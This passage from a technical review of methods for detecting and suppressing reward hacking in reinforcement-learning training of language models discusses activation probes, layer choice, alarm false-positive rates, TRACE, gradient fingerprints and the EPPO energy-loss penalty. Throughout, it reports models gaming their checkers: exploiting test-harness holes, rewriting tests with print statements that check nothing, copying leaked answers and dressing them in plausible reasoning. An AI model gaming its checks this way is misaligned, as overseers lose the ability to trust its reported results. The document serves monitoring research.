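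A threshold may not transfer between models either. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with a higher PRIME score than Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (0.82 vs. 0.78) but hacked less often (48% vs. 65%).

### Changing the reward and removing the directions

At about step 180, when roughly 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. In the copy trained on the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. Its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they switched this copy back to the flawed harness, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

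An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout the 80 steps in which the model hardly hacked. This would mislead a team that wants to know whether the current answers are honest, but it would be useful to a team about to reuse the model with another imperfect checker.

By contrast, the PRIME score of a copy trained on random rewards fell back to about 0.15. Beigi and colleagues do not report switching that copy back to the flawed harness. A slow return to hacking by that copy would have strengthened the case that the score predicts relapse, since the fast return after gold training could instead reflect how little the weights had changed.

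In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the three holes. Within 60 steps, 85% to 91% of the hacks in each copy used the remaining hole. The model's answers to the exploit question changed 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour did, which suggests that the questions can detect a shift towards a particular exploit. However, the model was shifting between hacks that the researchers already knew about.

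The activation directions became important again when Beigi and colleagues removed them from the running model. For a hidden state h and a direction v, the operation is

h′ = h − α (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

where α sets the strength, and α = 1 removes the whole component along v. They did this at one chosen layer for each of the three directions. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or directions built from shuffled labels. Coding accuracy without an evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction linked to coding success lowered it to 0.44.

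Removing the directions changed how the model wrote new solutions, even though the directions came from its assessments of finished ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the removal did not make the model honest. Ordinary failures increased, and fewer solutions passed the flawed tests while partly satisfying the complete ones. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions affect how the model responds to an evaluator, but they do not present removing them as a fix without side effects.

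### An early reading made in hindsight

Beigi and colleagues could not have taken the step-22 reading at step 22, because they computed the directions from the step-200 checkpoint, when hacking had already been frequent for dozens of steps. They chose this late checkpoint because it had the most examples with high and low scores, which is a sensible way to study how a signal develops. Detecting hacking during a new run would require directions from an earlier run that still worked on the new one, and they do not report that test.

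The probes' AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86 on unseen kinds of exploit make such a transfer more plausible. But all three kinds exploited the same test harness, and one model supplied both the answers and the hidden states. A maths model that puts a minus sign in front of its answers, or a chatbot that learns to write long refusals, might use quite different directions. The method also needs known hacks for its fixed set of solutions, and complete tests to identify them. A team with such tests could run them on fresh answers at every checkpoint, which in this study would have shown the gold pass rate starting to fall soon after step 100.

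The activation curves come from training on the flawed harness, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Measuring it would require matching curves from a run that used a sound harness from the start, which would show whether the first two signals appear whenever a model learns to code better.

### Probes on sparse features

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, use a more elaborate probe and apply it as the model generates its answer. They first pass each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses it as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They then standardise the features, compress them with principal component analysis and use logistic regression to estimate the probability of hacking for every token at each of the last four layers. They average these probabilities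 over tokens and layers to get one score per answer, and classify an answer as a hack if its score is 0.5 or more.

They trained six adapters (small sets of added weights) for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one control adapter on ordinary instructions, one hacking adapter on School of Reward Hacks (a dataset of answers that exploit a stated scoring rule), and four others on mixtures of the two. They trained the probe using only the control and hacking adapters. The table gives the probe's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

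| Share of hacking examples | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If it judged 82% of one adapter's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.82, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.90, about the same as Falcon's score at 100%. If there were no hacks in the top row, F1 for hacks would be undefined, so the 1.000 probably reflects agreement on honest answers. Falcon also has the same score at 10% and 90%, and at 50% and 100%, while Qwen repeats its score at 10% and 90%. These repeats could be due to coincidence, a small test set or a copying error.

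The training labels are a bigger concern. As Jiang and colleagues point out, they record which adapter wrote the text, not whether a particular answer was a hack. The two datasets probably differ in tone, length and formatting, so a classifier could learn to recognise the style of one dataset. Its average score rose with the share of hacking examples, as a style detector's score would have.

The timing of the signal may be more useful to someone designing a monitor. In Llama, the hacking probability was high early in the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen it rose towards the end, as it did in Falcon when hacking examples made up 5% or 10% of the training data. At higher shares, Falcon's was more even. Each model kept its pattern whether it reasoned for 64 tokens or 512. A monitor that read only the first part of an answer might therefore work for Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

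The paper is unclear about how Wilhelm and colleagues trained the adapters to hack. The main text describes fine-tuning on hacking examples, which sounds like supervised training, but an appendix says they used GRPO. GRPO needs a reward for sampled answers, and the paper does not describe one. They compared finished adapters and did not track the signal during training, so the study does not show how far in advance the signal could warn of hacking.

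### Which layer to read

The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report (2024)* lists 48 layers for the 14-billion-parameter model, so layers 22, 28 and 34 in Beigi and colleagues' study are about 46%, 58% and 71% of the way through the network. All three signals first became readable before the last quarter of the network.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for deception in *Caught in the Act*. They asked six models from the Qwen2.5 family to argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and declined only slightly after that, so the results do not suggest that the last layer is useless. Arguing for a wrong answer when instructed to is also very different from learning to exploit a reward.

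Results for general text tasks support the same conclusion. *Layer by Layer (2025)* reports that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often near the middle. The best of many layers will often beat any one fixed layer by chance, so this comparison somewhat favours the intermediate layers, but the larger gaps are hard to explain by chance alone.

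Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the exact layer may matter less when a team has plenty of data and combines several layers. They used a validation procedure to select from 88 probes, drawn from 22 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, and kept all 88. Their best single probe read layers 18 and 24, at 50% and 67% of the depth. For probes that read the model's state after it was asked whether it had responded truthfully, widening the choice from 12 layers to all 36 changed the AUROC by at most 0.001.

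The claim that the last layer is the most consistent is about energy loss. The last layer may be the right place to measure that and still be a poor default for a probe, because the layer where a norm changes most need not be the layer where a concept is easiest to detect. Training could shrink the last layer's output without making hacks any easier to separate from honest answers there. It could also move the two apart in a middle layer without changing any norm.

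The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect this. When the model generates a later token, its attention uses information about earlier tokens from the inputs to each block. The last block's output is used only to compute the next-token scores. If the model represents that a solution would pass the tests without being correct, and this affects what it writes fifty tokens later, that information must be present before the last block's output. It may survive into that output, because each block adds to what is already there, but it only needs to be clear there if it affects the very next token.

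*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs (2025)* provides some evidence for this division between layers. Its probes recovered factual and numerical attributes well from the intermediate layers. When the researchers applied the model's output matrix to each layer, the knowledge appeared as words mainly in the later layers.

Preparing the next token can also make a concept harder to detect by adding unrelated variation. Suppose hacks and honest answers differ by 2 units on average along the probe's direction, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92. If later layers add information about grammar and word choice that doubles the standard deviation, the AUROC falls to 0.76, even though the average difference is still 2 units. With enough labelled examples, a probe could find a direction that avoids some of this variation,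 but there may be only a few hacks to learn from early in a training run.

The best layer probably also depends on which token is probed. Just before a model writes a minus sign that fools a faulty maths checker, the last layer must contain the information that makes that sign likely. A probe on the last layer might work well at that token but poorly in the middle of the reasoning, where the next word could be "therefore" whether the answer is honest or a hack.

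For a 48-layer model, a team could store activations from every fourth layer and the last one, train a probe on each, and compare the probes on validation prompts. Averaging the standardised scores of the best few probes would make the result less dependent on any one layer. The team should fix its choice before the new run, because choosing the layer with the earliest rise afterwards would exaggerate the lead time.

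A probe may find only one of many useful directions. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another. They found about 20 directions related to deception in a 3-billion-parameter model, and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Two probes with the same AUROC may therefore use different information, and one may fail on a new kind of hack that the other detects. For this reason, the test on unseen hacks should use the exact probe that the team plans to deploy.

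## Testing whether an internal alarm adds to cheaper checks

An internal signal can detect hacks accurately and still be useless if the KL divergence, or a few lines of code that scan the answers, would have detected them just as early. None of the studies of energy loss, rank or probes described so far compared its signal with such checks on held-out training runs. The comparison is easy to design but takes more training runs than most papers report. Researchers have carried out parts of it, and the simple checks often did nearly as well as the internal signal.

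### A test that the alarm could fail

A fair test fixes every choice before anyone looks at the runs used for scoring:

1. Choose the statistic on development runs. Write down everything that affects the number, including the layer, the text, the averaging, and whether a rise or a fall counts as bad.
2. Set the threshold on healthy runs, which use the same model, prompts, learning rate and number of steps but a reward without the flaw. Note the worst value that the statistic reaches in each run, and take the worst of those as the threshold.
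3. Apply the alarm unchanged to new runs, some healthy and some with a flawed reward. At least one flaw should be of a kind that the development runs did not contain.
4. Record the lead time for each hacking run, and count a hacking run without an alarm as a miss. For each healthy run, record whether the alarm ever went off.
5. Put the cheap signals through the same four steps.

In step 2, if the alarm threshold is the worst value from nine healthy runs, a similar new healthy run has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a false alarm, because each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the worst value. Lowering that rate to 1 in 20 takes 19 earlier healthy runs. Confirming the rate also takes many runs, since an alarm with no false alarms in ten healthy test runs could still, at 95% confidence, have a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. By this standard, energy loss has not yet reached step 2, because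 nobody has published its false-alarm rate.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes the most important of these controls, a model trained in the same environment with the loophole removed. In RLHF, where no one can remove every flaw from a reward model, the nearest equivalent is probably a run with a strong KL penalty in which human raters confirm that the answers kept improving.

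The cheap signals in step 5 each have their own blind spot:

| Check | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward curve | None | Rises with real progress too |
| KL divergence | One pass of the SFT model | Grows in healthy runs |
| Next-token entropy | Almost none | Can fall when a model becomes rightly confident |
| Answer length | None | Misses hacks of normal length |
| String match or a stricter checker | A little code | Someone must know what to look for |
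| Language model that judges 100 answers | 100 model calls | Misses hacks that look like honest work |

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares a language-model judge and an activation probe with a simple string match for detecting whether a model relied on a hint in its prompt. The string match flags every response whose answer equals the hint.

### Why everything that drifts looks like a warning

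If a statistic rises by the same amount at every training step and the hack rate rises with the square of the step number, their correlation over the run is 0.97, whatever the statistic measures. The number of tokens processed so far would correlate with hacking just as strongly.

Beigi and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their models on questions unrelated to coding. The PRIME score explained 77% of the variation between checkpoints in how often the model gave misaligned answers, but they caution that the fit could reflect a shared time trend, since both quantities rise during training. They note that the PRIME score rose about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did. This order is only weak evidence, though, because among quantities that rise during training, some must rise before others.

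Comparing runs at the same training step removes the trend they share. At step 60, for example, a team would compare the statistic between runs that later hacked and runs that never did. The sample size is then the number of runs, however many checkpoints each one has. With three runs of each kind, a useless statistic would rank all the hacking runs above all the healthy ones 1 time in 20. A team that tried 20 unrelated combinations of layer and statistic should expect one such result by chance.

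Matching on the current hack rate, as Beigi and colleagues did, instead tests whether the signal predicts more than a count of current hacks would. An alarm needs to pass both tests. If there are enough runs, a simple way to combine them is to fit a model that predicts future hacking from the step, the hack rate and the simpler checks, then add the internal signal and measure how much the forecasts improve on new runs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar measure for single conversations, the "black-to-white boost", which is the gain when a monitor receives a probe's scores as well as the text.

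That gain may be small. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Across four Qwen and Gemma models, monitors with access to the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Control monitors, which used a fresh pass over the same text in a different layout, reached 0.95 to 0.97. Access to the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best control.

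An even simpler measure, the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96 and required no trained monitor. The answer scores come from the output matrix, directly after the final layer. The test used finished models rather than checkpoints from a training run, and each answer was a single token, which favours a measure based on answer scores. Still, any last-layer statistic should outperform the output probabilities before a team adopts it.

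### An alarm on one answer and an alarm on a whole run

Suppose 2% of a policy model's answers are hacks, and a probe flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the probe flags 18 of the 20 hacks and 49 of the 980 honest answers. Only 18 of the 67 flagged answers, or about 27%, are hacks.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also sets the thresholds of its probes and language-model judges at a 5% false-positive rate, measured on validation data, so these settings are not unusually bad. If a team blocked or penalised every flagged answer at this stage of training, nearly three quarters of those answers would be honest. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% while still catching the same number of hacks would raise the share of real hacks among the flagged answers to 79%.

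An alarm on the whole run can tolerate many more mistakes because it depends only on the share of flagged answers. The probe flags 5% of answers when there are no hacks and 6.7% when 2% of answers are hacks. In a sample of 1,000 answers, that means 67 flags instead of 50, a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations. In a sample of 10,000, the difference is nearly 8 standard deviations. The team could then be almost certain that something had changed, but they still wouldn't know which flagged answers were hacks.

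This calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 5% throughout training. If the policy model merely learns a new writing style and the rate on honest answers drifts to 6.7%, the alarm flags the same share of answers as it would if 2% were hacks. More samples would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. The team can measure this drift only on healthy runs.

Checking often also adds false alarms. If each of 100 checkpoints had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run would have a 63% chance of at least one. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Step 2 accounts for repeated checks by using the worst value from an entire run instead of a typical value from one checkpoint.

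### A small experiment in which a string match beat a probe

In July 2026 one researcher compared a probe directly with simple checks, using a free GPU and the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The researcher used GRPO to train the model to evaluate an arithmetic expression from left to right and give the result after a marker, rewarding correct results.

The experiment began with a healthy run, which came after some false starts. In one of these, the model learned to give its answer before the reasoning, which made the reasoning pointless. In the healthy run, accuracy on sampled answers rose from 50% to 89%. The researcher then ran the original and trained models over the same correct answers. On average, the weights in each matrix had changed by only about 0.03%. The activations had changed much more, with the relative change growing from near zero at the input to about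 0.25 at the last layer. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights changed the deep activations roughly 100 times less than training did.

The last layer changed the most in a run without any reward hacking, so an alarm that only measured how far that layer had moved from the SFT model would have measured a large change. The random-noise control shows that training moves the activations in a particular way, but not that the reward caused this. A run with shuffled rewards would have been a better comparison.

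For the second part, the researcher planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. This had no effect, because the model never produced that wrong answer and GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then made the hack easy to find by printing the wrong number in the prompt as "a previous attempt", showing one worked example that copied it, and lengthening the expressions to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0% to 100% and true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

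The researcher trained a probe at every layer to separate hacks from honest answers, with the data split by prompt:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average over the written answer, best layer | AUROC 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few written tokens | AUROC 0.996 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt, before writing | AUROC 0.565 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |
| Size of the numerical answer | AUROC 0.98 |
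| The model's own output probability | AUROC 0.91 |
| String match between the answer and the number in the prompt | No errors |

The probe's AUROC of 0.998 was slightly lower than that of a string match and barely higher than that of the answer's size, which worked because the all-plus result tends to be larger than the true one. Without these comparisons, the probe's score would look impressive. A hacked answer was only a few tokens long, and those tokens already contained the copied number, so the probe's high score on the first few tokens isn't an early warning. Before the model wrote anything, the probe's performance was close to chance.

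The researcher then tried to produce a hack that was harder to spot by making the checker reject answers with fewer than four lines of working. The checker did not test whether the working was right, so the model could have written plausible steps and ended with the copied number. But it never learned to do this. The hack rate reached 6% once and fell back to zero, while true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Fake working was apparently too rare in the model's samples for GRPO to reinforce it.

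The experiment used one small model on a toy task, with one run of each kind. The probe came from the trained checkpoint, so its score doesn't measure lead time. The jump from 0 to 100% in five steps also left hardly any lead time to gain. The string match had an unfair advantage because the researcher had planted the hack and knew which string to match. A team facing an unknown flaw would have to compare answers with an independent source of correct ones. In arithmetic this is possible and would have caught the hack just as well, but it isn't possible in every task.

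The disguised hack did not appear here, but that may be specific to this set-up. In Wang, Joshi and colleagues' experiments with a leaked answer, a 3-billion-parameter model did learn to write plausible reasoning around the leak. A string match would not have detected this, because the leaked answer was correct and a model that honestly solved the problem would have given the same answer.

### Forecasting from the text and the scores alone

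In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tested how much a team can predict without any hidden states. The models were about the size of GPT-2 and were trained with several versions of PPO and with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The data covered 61 checkpoints and 64 prompts, and pairing answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints gave 1,920 transitions. Abahana counted a transition as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude model's rating of helpfulness fell, which happened in 127 cases (6.6%).

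The forecasting models used only information from before each transition: the reward score, ratings from two language-model judges and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, an estimate of the KL divergence, and the length, variety and repetitiveness of the answer. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.821 and a random forest 0.813. (Adding the changes in the scores raised these to 0.974 and 1.000, but those changes define the label.)

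The logistic model had an AUROC of 0.82 and caught 79% of the hacking transitions, but its precision was only 16.7%. In a test set of about 576 transitions with 38 hacks, that means about 180 flags, of which 30 were right. Its average precision was 0.256, about four times what guessing would give. Abahana recommends using the forecasts to decide which prompts and checkpoints to examine more closely, which seems right.

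The judge's earlier rating had the largest weight in the logistic model (0.96), followed by answer length (0.48), variety of words (0.45) and the reward score (−0.43). The KL divergence (−0.28) and the reward model's uncertainty (−0.16) had smaller weights. The judge's rating also ranked first in the random forest, followed by the KL divergence, reward score and length, which were close together.

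Part of this may be regression to the mean. If an answer happens to get a high rating from the judge and a low score from the reward model, the next answer is more likely to have a lower rating and a higher score, even if the model hasn't changed. Abahana defines hacking as this same combination of a falling rating and a rising score. The signs of the two weights fit this explanation. Sampling two sets of answers from the same checkpoint and counting the apparent hacks between them would measure the effect. The DPO and SFT comparisons had no hacking transitions, but they can't show whether regression to the mean is responsible, because neither score changed in most of their transitions.

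Abahana also split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test data. The paper discloses this and claims only prediction within one set of runs. A test on new runs might give a much lower AUROC.

The comparison between averages and individual prompts is more convincing. In 3 of 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking although some individual prompts did. In one interval of the most aggressive PPO run, 18.8% of prompts had the hacking pattern while the average reward fell and the average rating rose. Dashboards usually show energy loss and rank as averages over many prompts, so they could also hide hacking on individual prompts. Keeping the values for each prompt takes almost no extra resources.

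### Cutting the reasoning short

Two detectors do more than read the answer but don't use hidden states. The first is TRACE, the reasoning score by Wang, Joshi and colleagues discussed earlier as a template for testing energy loss. It is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. For each answer, TRACE cuts the written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the average training reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

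If TRACE cuts off the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length, a model that copies a leaked answer might get average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area under the reward curve of about 0.98. A model that needs its reasoning might get 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of about 0.28. TRACE flags answers whose area is above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

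To label hacks independently, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, or removed the flaw from the checker, and checked whether the model still succeeded. They compared TRACE with a language model that read the written reasoning. In one maths test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the language-model reader levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language-model reader scored below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the maths problems leaked their answers, TRACE's F1 still passed 0.8 once the hacking began.

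TRACE also caught the minus-sign hack of a faulty maths checker, because the models already gave negative answers when forced to stop early.

TRACE does not go off in healthy runs, but it rises at about the same time as the reward, so it can detect a problem but gives little advance warning. It also needs written reasoning. One 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip the reasoning, so Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to exclude that model. Models that write far more than they need on easy problems would score too high, and a starting model that already hacks would raise the threshold. Cutting the reasoning at ten points and sampling five times at each takes 50 short continuations per answer, which is practical for a few hundred answers per checkpoint but not for every training sample.

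### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look instead at how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Their method, GRIFT, has four steps:

1. Pick the five layers that change the hidden states most, measured by the cosine similarity between each layer and the one before it.
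2. Attach small adapters to those layers and compute the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the adapter weights.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

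GRIFT's F1 was around 0.8 on multiple-choice logic puzzles, where a model can earn the reward by guessing, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a language model reading the reasoning. On code, the scores were roughly 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, in the same order. GRIFT scored 0.77 at step 5 and 0.76 at step 10 on maths problems with leaked answers, while the other two methods reached at most 0.53 and 0.43 in the early steps.

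Hacking was already under way at the "early" step 5, when the maths answers analysed included 109 hacks and 261 honest answers. By step 20, over 90% of answers were hacks and GRIFT's F1 had fallen to 0.16. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that the clustering tends to form groups of similar size, but by then hacks far outnumbered honest answers. Flagging every answer as a hack would have given an F1 of about 0.96. Clustering also always returns two groups, even in a healthy run, and the paper does not report how often the method would raise an alarm in such a run.

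The language model can label too many answers as honest. On code, it judged at least 94% of the answers it read from the "honest" cluster to be honest, but tests with a wrong hint put the share at 55% to 59%. The share in the other cluster was only 9% to 10%, so the method ranked the two clusters correctly but did not cleanly separate honest answers from dishonest ones.

Wang, Pham and colleagues also clustered the hidden states from the same layers. On the maths problems, this gave an F1 of 0.61 to 0.66 up to step 15, below GRIFT but above clustering of ordinary text embeddings (0.50 to 0.58). A supervised linear classifier on the hidden states stayed near 0.49, and they conclude that a linear classifier cannot detect the hacks. I doubt this, because the classifier had labels and still did worse than unlabelled clustering of the same kind of data, which points to a problem in how they trained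 or scored it. Neither simple features such as word count nor the size of the gradient separated hacks from honest answers.

Wang, Pham and colleagues report that GRIFT takes an average of 2.8 minutes per sample, or 10.2 minutes without layer selection. At 2.8 minutes each, 500 answers would take about 23 hours. Computing a single gradient on a model with 4 billion parameters normally takes seconds, so the unit in their table may be wrong, and a team should time the method before ruling it out.

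They tested whether the detector was good enough to act on by stopping a maths run at step 10, sampling correct-looking answers, discarding the suspected hacks and fine-tuning on the rest. True accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1% with GRIFT, 35.0% with TRACE and 32.0% with random selection. A model trained without the leak reached 48.4%. On code, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 23.3% with GRIFT. TRACE had a respectable F1 on code, but accuracy fell to 15.4% with it, no better than the 15.9% with random selection.

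### Where an internal signal could still earn its cost

With verifiable rewards, the best use of a limited budget is often to run a second, stricter checker on a sample of answers. A checker that is too slow for training may still be fast enough to grade 200 answers at each checkpoint. An internal signal is more useful where no such checker exists.

An internal alarm might help when the reward comes from a learned model. If that model over-values confident, padded answers, there is no fixed string to search for, and the padding may grow gradually. Human raters are slow, and language-model judges may share the reward model's biases. Energy loss was developed for this setting, but it would still have to provide information beyond what answer length and a judge reading 100 answers provide.

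Even the imprecise probe from the base-rate example would be valuable for work that takes an expert a long time to check, such as a long proof or a large change to a program. If 2% of answers are hacks, an expert has to check 50 random answers, on average, to find one, but only 3.7 flagged answers. At half an hour per answer, the time per hack found falls from 25 hours to less than 2. The probe only has to rank answers reasonably well, and the expert's verdicts provide labels for the next probe.

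An internal alarm probably adds the most when a shortcut leaves no trace in the written reasoning. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a small calculation, the model had to write out some of the calculation, and a 72-billion-parameter model reading the reasoning could catch the hack. The same reader missed hacks that copied a plain answer, because copying needs no visible work. Oldfield and colleagues report a result that may be related. Original activations helped noticeably more on examples where lightly rewording the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which makes the text alone a poor guide to what the model did.

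Activations can also reveal a problem before the answer is finished. A monitor like the one in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* could stop a coding agent before it deletes a test file. A string match on the finished answer would come too late, although a language model reading the partial text could also stop the agent in time.

The leaked-answer task, already suggested for energy loss, would also suit the other final-layer signals, because swapping in a wrong hint reliably shows whether the model is copying the leaked answer. Ten runs with the leak and ten without would show whether energy loss, effective rank or a probe score changes before the hacking starts, and only in the runs with the leak.

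## Putting the signal into the training reward

When the signal warns of overfitting, a team can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, repair the reward, or subtract the signal from the reward and keep training. Subtracting the signal is appealing when nobody knows what is wrong with the reward. Miao and colleagues subtracted energy loss, and judges preferred the resulting models to those trained with ordinary PPO. It is less clear that energy loss was the reason. Also, once training pushes a signal down, the signal may no longer work as a warning.

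### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to the signal is to stop training, and this can work better than a penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tested this on Llama2-7B, where the signal was the share of answers identified as unusual using a reward model. On both sets of dialogue prompts, stopping on this signal gave a better model than training with a KL penalty.

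Returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with the same reward probably only delays the problem. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the function that tested their code. The models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but most attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that their solutions couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that checked nothing. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions. Rolling back to step 20 would have restored a model that looked honest but was about five steps from successful hacking.

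Fixing the reward is better when the team can find the flaw. Using easier problems can also help. When Wu and Tang replaced medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward from legitimate solutions and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B still did.

### How EPPO changes the reward

Miao and colleagues call their method energy loss-aware PPO, or EPPO. It replaces the reward r with

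r̂ = r − η · | ΔE_SFT − ΔE_policy |

where ΔE is the energy loss in the last layer and η sets the strength of the penalty. The SFT values are the ones stored before training, so the SFT model doesn't have to run again.

The penalty applies to changes in either direction. If the SFT model's energy loss is 3 and η is 2, a rise to 5.5 or a fall to 0.5 reduces the policy model's reward by 5 points. Miao and colleagues treat this as equivalent to penalising only increases, because energy loss consistently rose in their plain PPO runs. But it may not keep rising once the penalty holds it down, and they give no evidence that a fall indicates hacking. Testing a version that penalises only increases would show whether the direction matters.

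The penalty is also somewhat noisy. If energy loss varies between answers to the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5, two answers from the unchanged SFT model would differ by about 0.56 on average. The policy model would therefore receive a penalty before training had changed it. Storing the average energy loss over several SFT answers would reduce this noise.

PPO treats the reward as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through the energy loss calculation. The penalty makes answers with an unusual energy loss less likely, but does not directly optimize the norms.

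### What EPPO achieved

The fairest comparison is with PPO plus a KL penalty, since plain PPO ended in obvious hacking. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B:

| Judge | Test prompts | EPPO wins | Ties | EPPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Anthropic-Helpful | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | Anthropic-Harmless | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | AlpacaFarm | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Reddit summaries | 57% | 25% | 18% |
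| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaFarm | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reddit summaries | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Two human experts | AlpacaFarm | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Two human experts | Reddit summaries | 51% | 29% | 20% |

The human experts did not know which model had written each answer. Their agreement with GPT-4 makes it unlikely that EPPO had merely fit one judge's preferences. EPPO's advantage was smaller with some other models. On Anthropic-Harmless, Mistral-7B trained with EPPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%.

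The win-rate curves support the same conclusion. EPPO's win rate did not decline late in training as plain PPO's did, and it reached a higher level than that of PPO with a KL penalty. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacks also largely disappeared. Energy loss stayed low too, but that isn't separate evidence of success, because the penalty targets it directly.

Miao and colleagues tried eight values of η, from 5 to 40, and report that performance was fairly robust to the choice. They tried only five KL coefficients, spread over a 5,000-fold range, so they tuned EPPO more finely. The finer tuning probably doesn't explain EPPO's lead. On AlpacaFarm, EPPO won 56% to 17% against a KL coefficient of 0.001, 51% to 20% against 0.01, and 58% to 18% against 0.1. A coefficient between these might have done slightly better, but EPPO's lead was large.

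They also interpret EPPO as entropy regularisation, but this interpretation relies on the corollary whose proof fails. Comparing next-token entropy in runs with and without the penalty would test it directly.

### Energy loss or less drift?

The results show that EPPO's penalty is useful in this setting, but not that energy loss causes hacking or is a particularly good quantity to penalise. The penalty grows when the policy model moves away from the SFT model in a way that changes energy loss, so it limits drift, and limiting drift reduces hacking however drift is measured.

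EPPO may do better than a KL penalty simply because it restricts the model less. The KL penalty depends on the probability of every token, while EPPO reduces a whole answer to one number and lets the model change anything that doesn't affect that number. If this explains the improvement, some other number might work just as well.

One control would apply the same penalty to a layer in the middle of the network. If that worked equally well, the last layer would have no special role. Another would replace the L1 norm with a random projection, which multiplies each entry by +1 or −1 and adds up the results, with the signs drawn at random once before training. If penalising changes in that sum reduced hacking as much as the energy penalty, the benefit would come from loosely constraining the model to stay near the SFT model, not from energy. Each control would need its own search for the best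 coefficient because the sums have different scales.

A third test would compare runs at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. If EPPO produced better answers at equal divergence, it would be doing more than slowing the policy model's drift from the SFT model. The comparison should also include plain PPO stopped at its best checkpoint.

Miao and colleagues do not report any of these controls, and probably nobody else has run them, since no independent group appears to have repeated even the basic measurement. The closest substitute is their comparison with a length penalty, which also depends on one number per answer. EPPO beat the length penalty 58% to 16% on AlpacaFarm and 46% to 22% on summaries, so not every single-number penalty works as well. But the length penalty favours short answers regardless of how long the SFT model's answers are, so this comparison doesn't test the effect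 of penalising drift.

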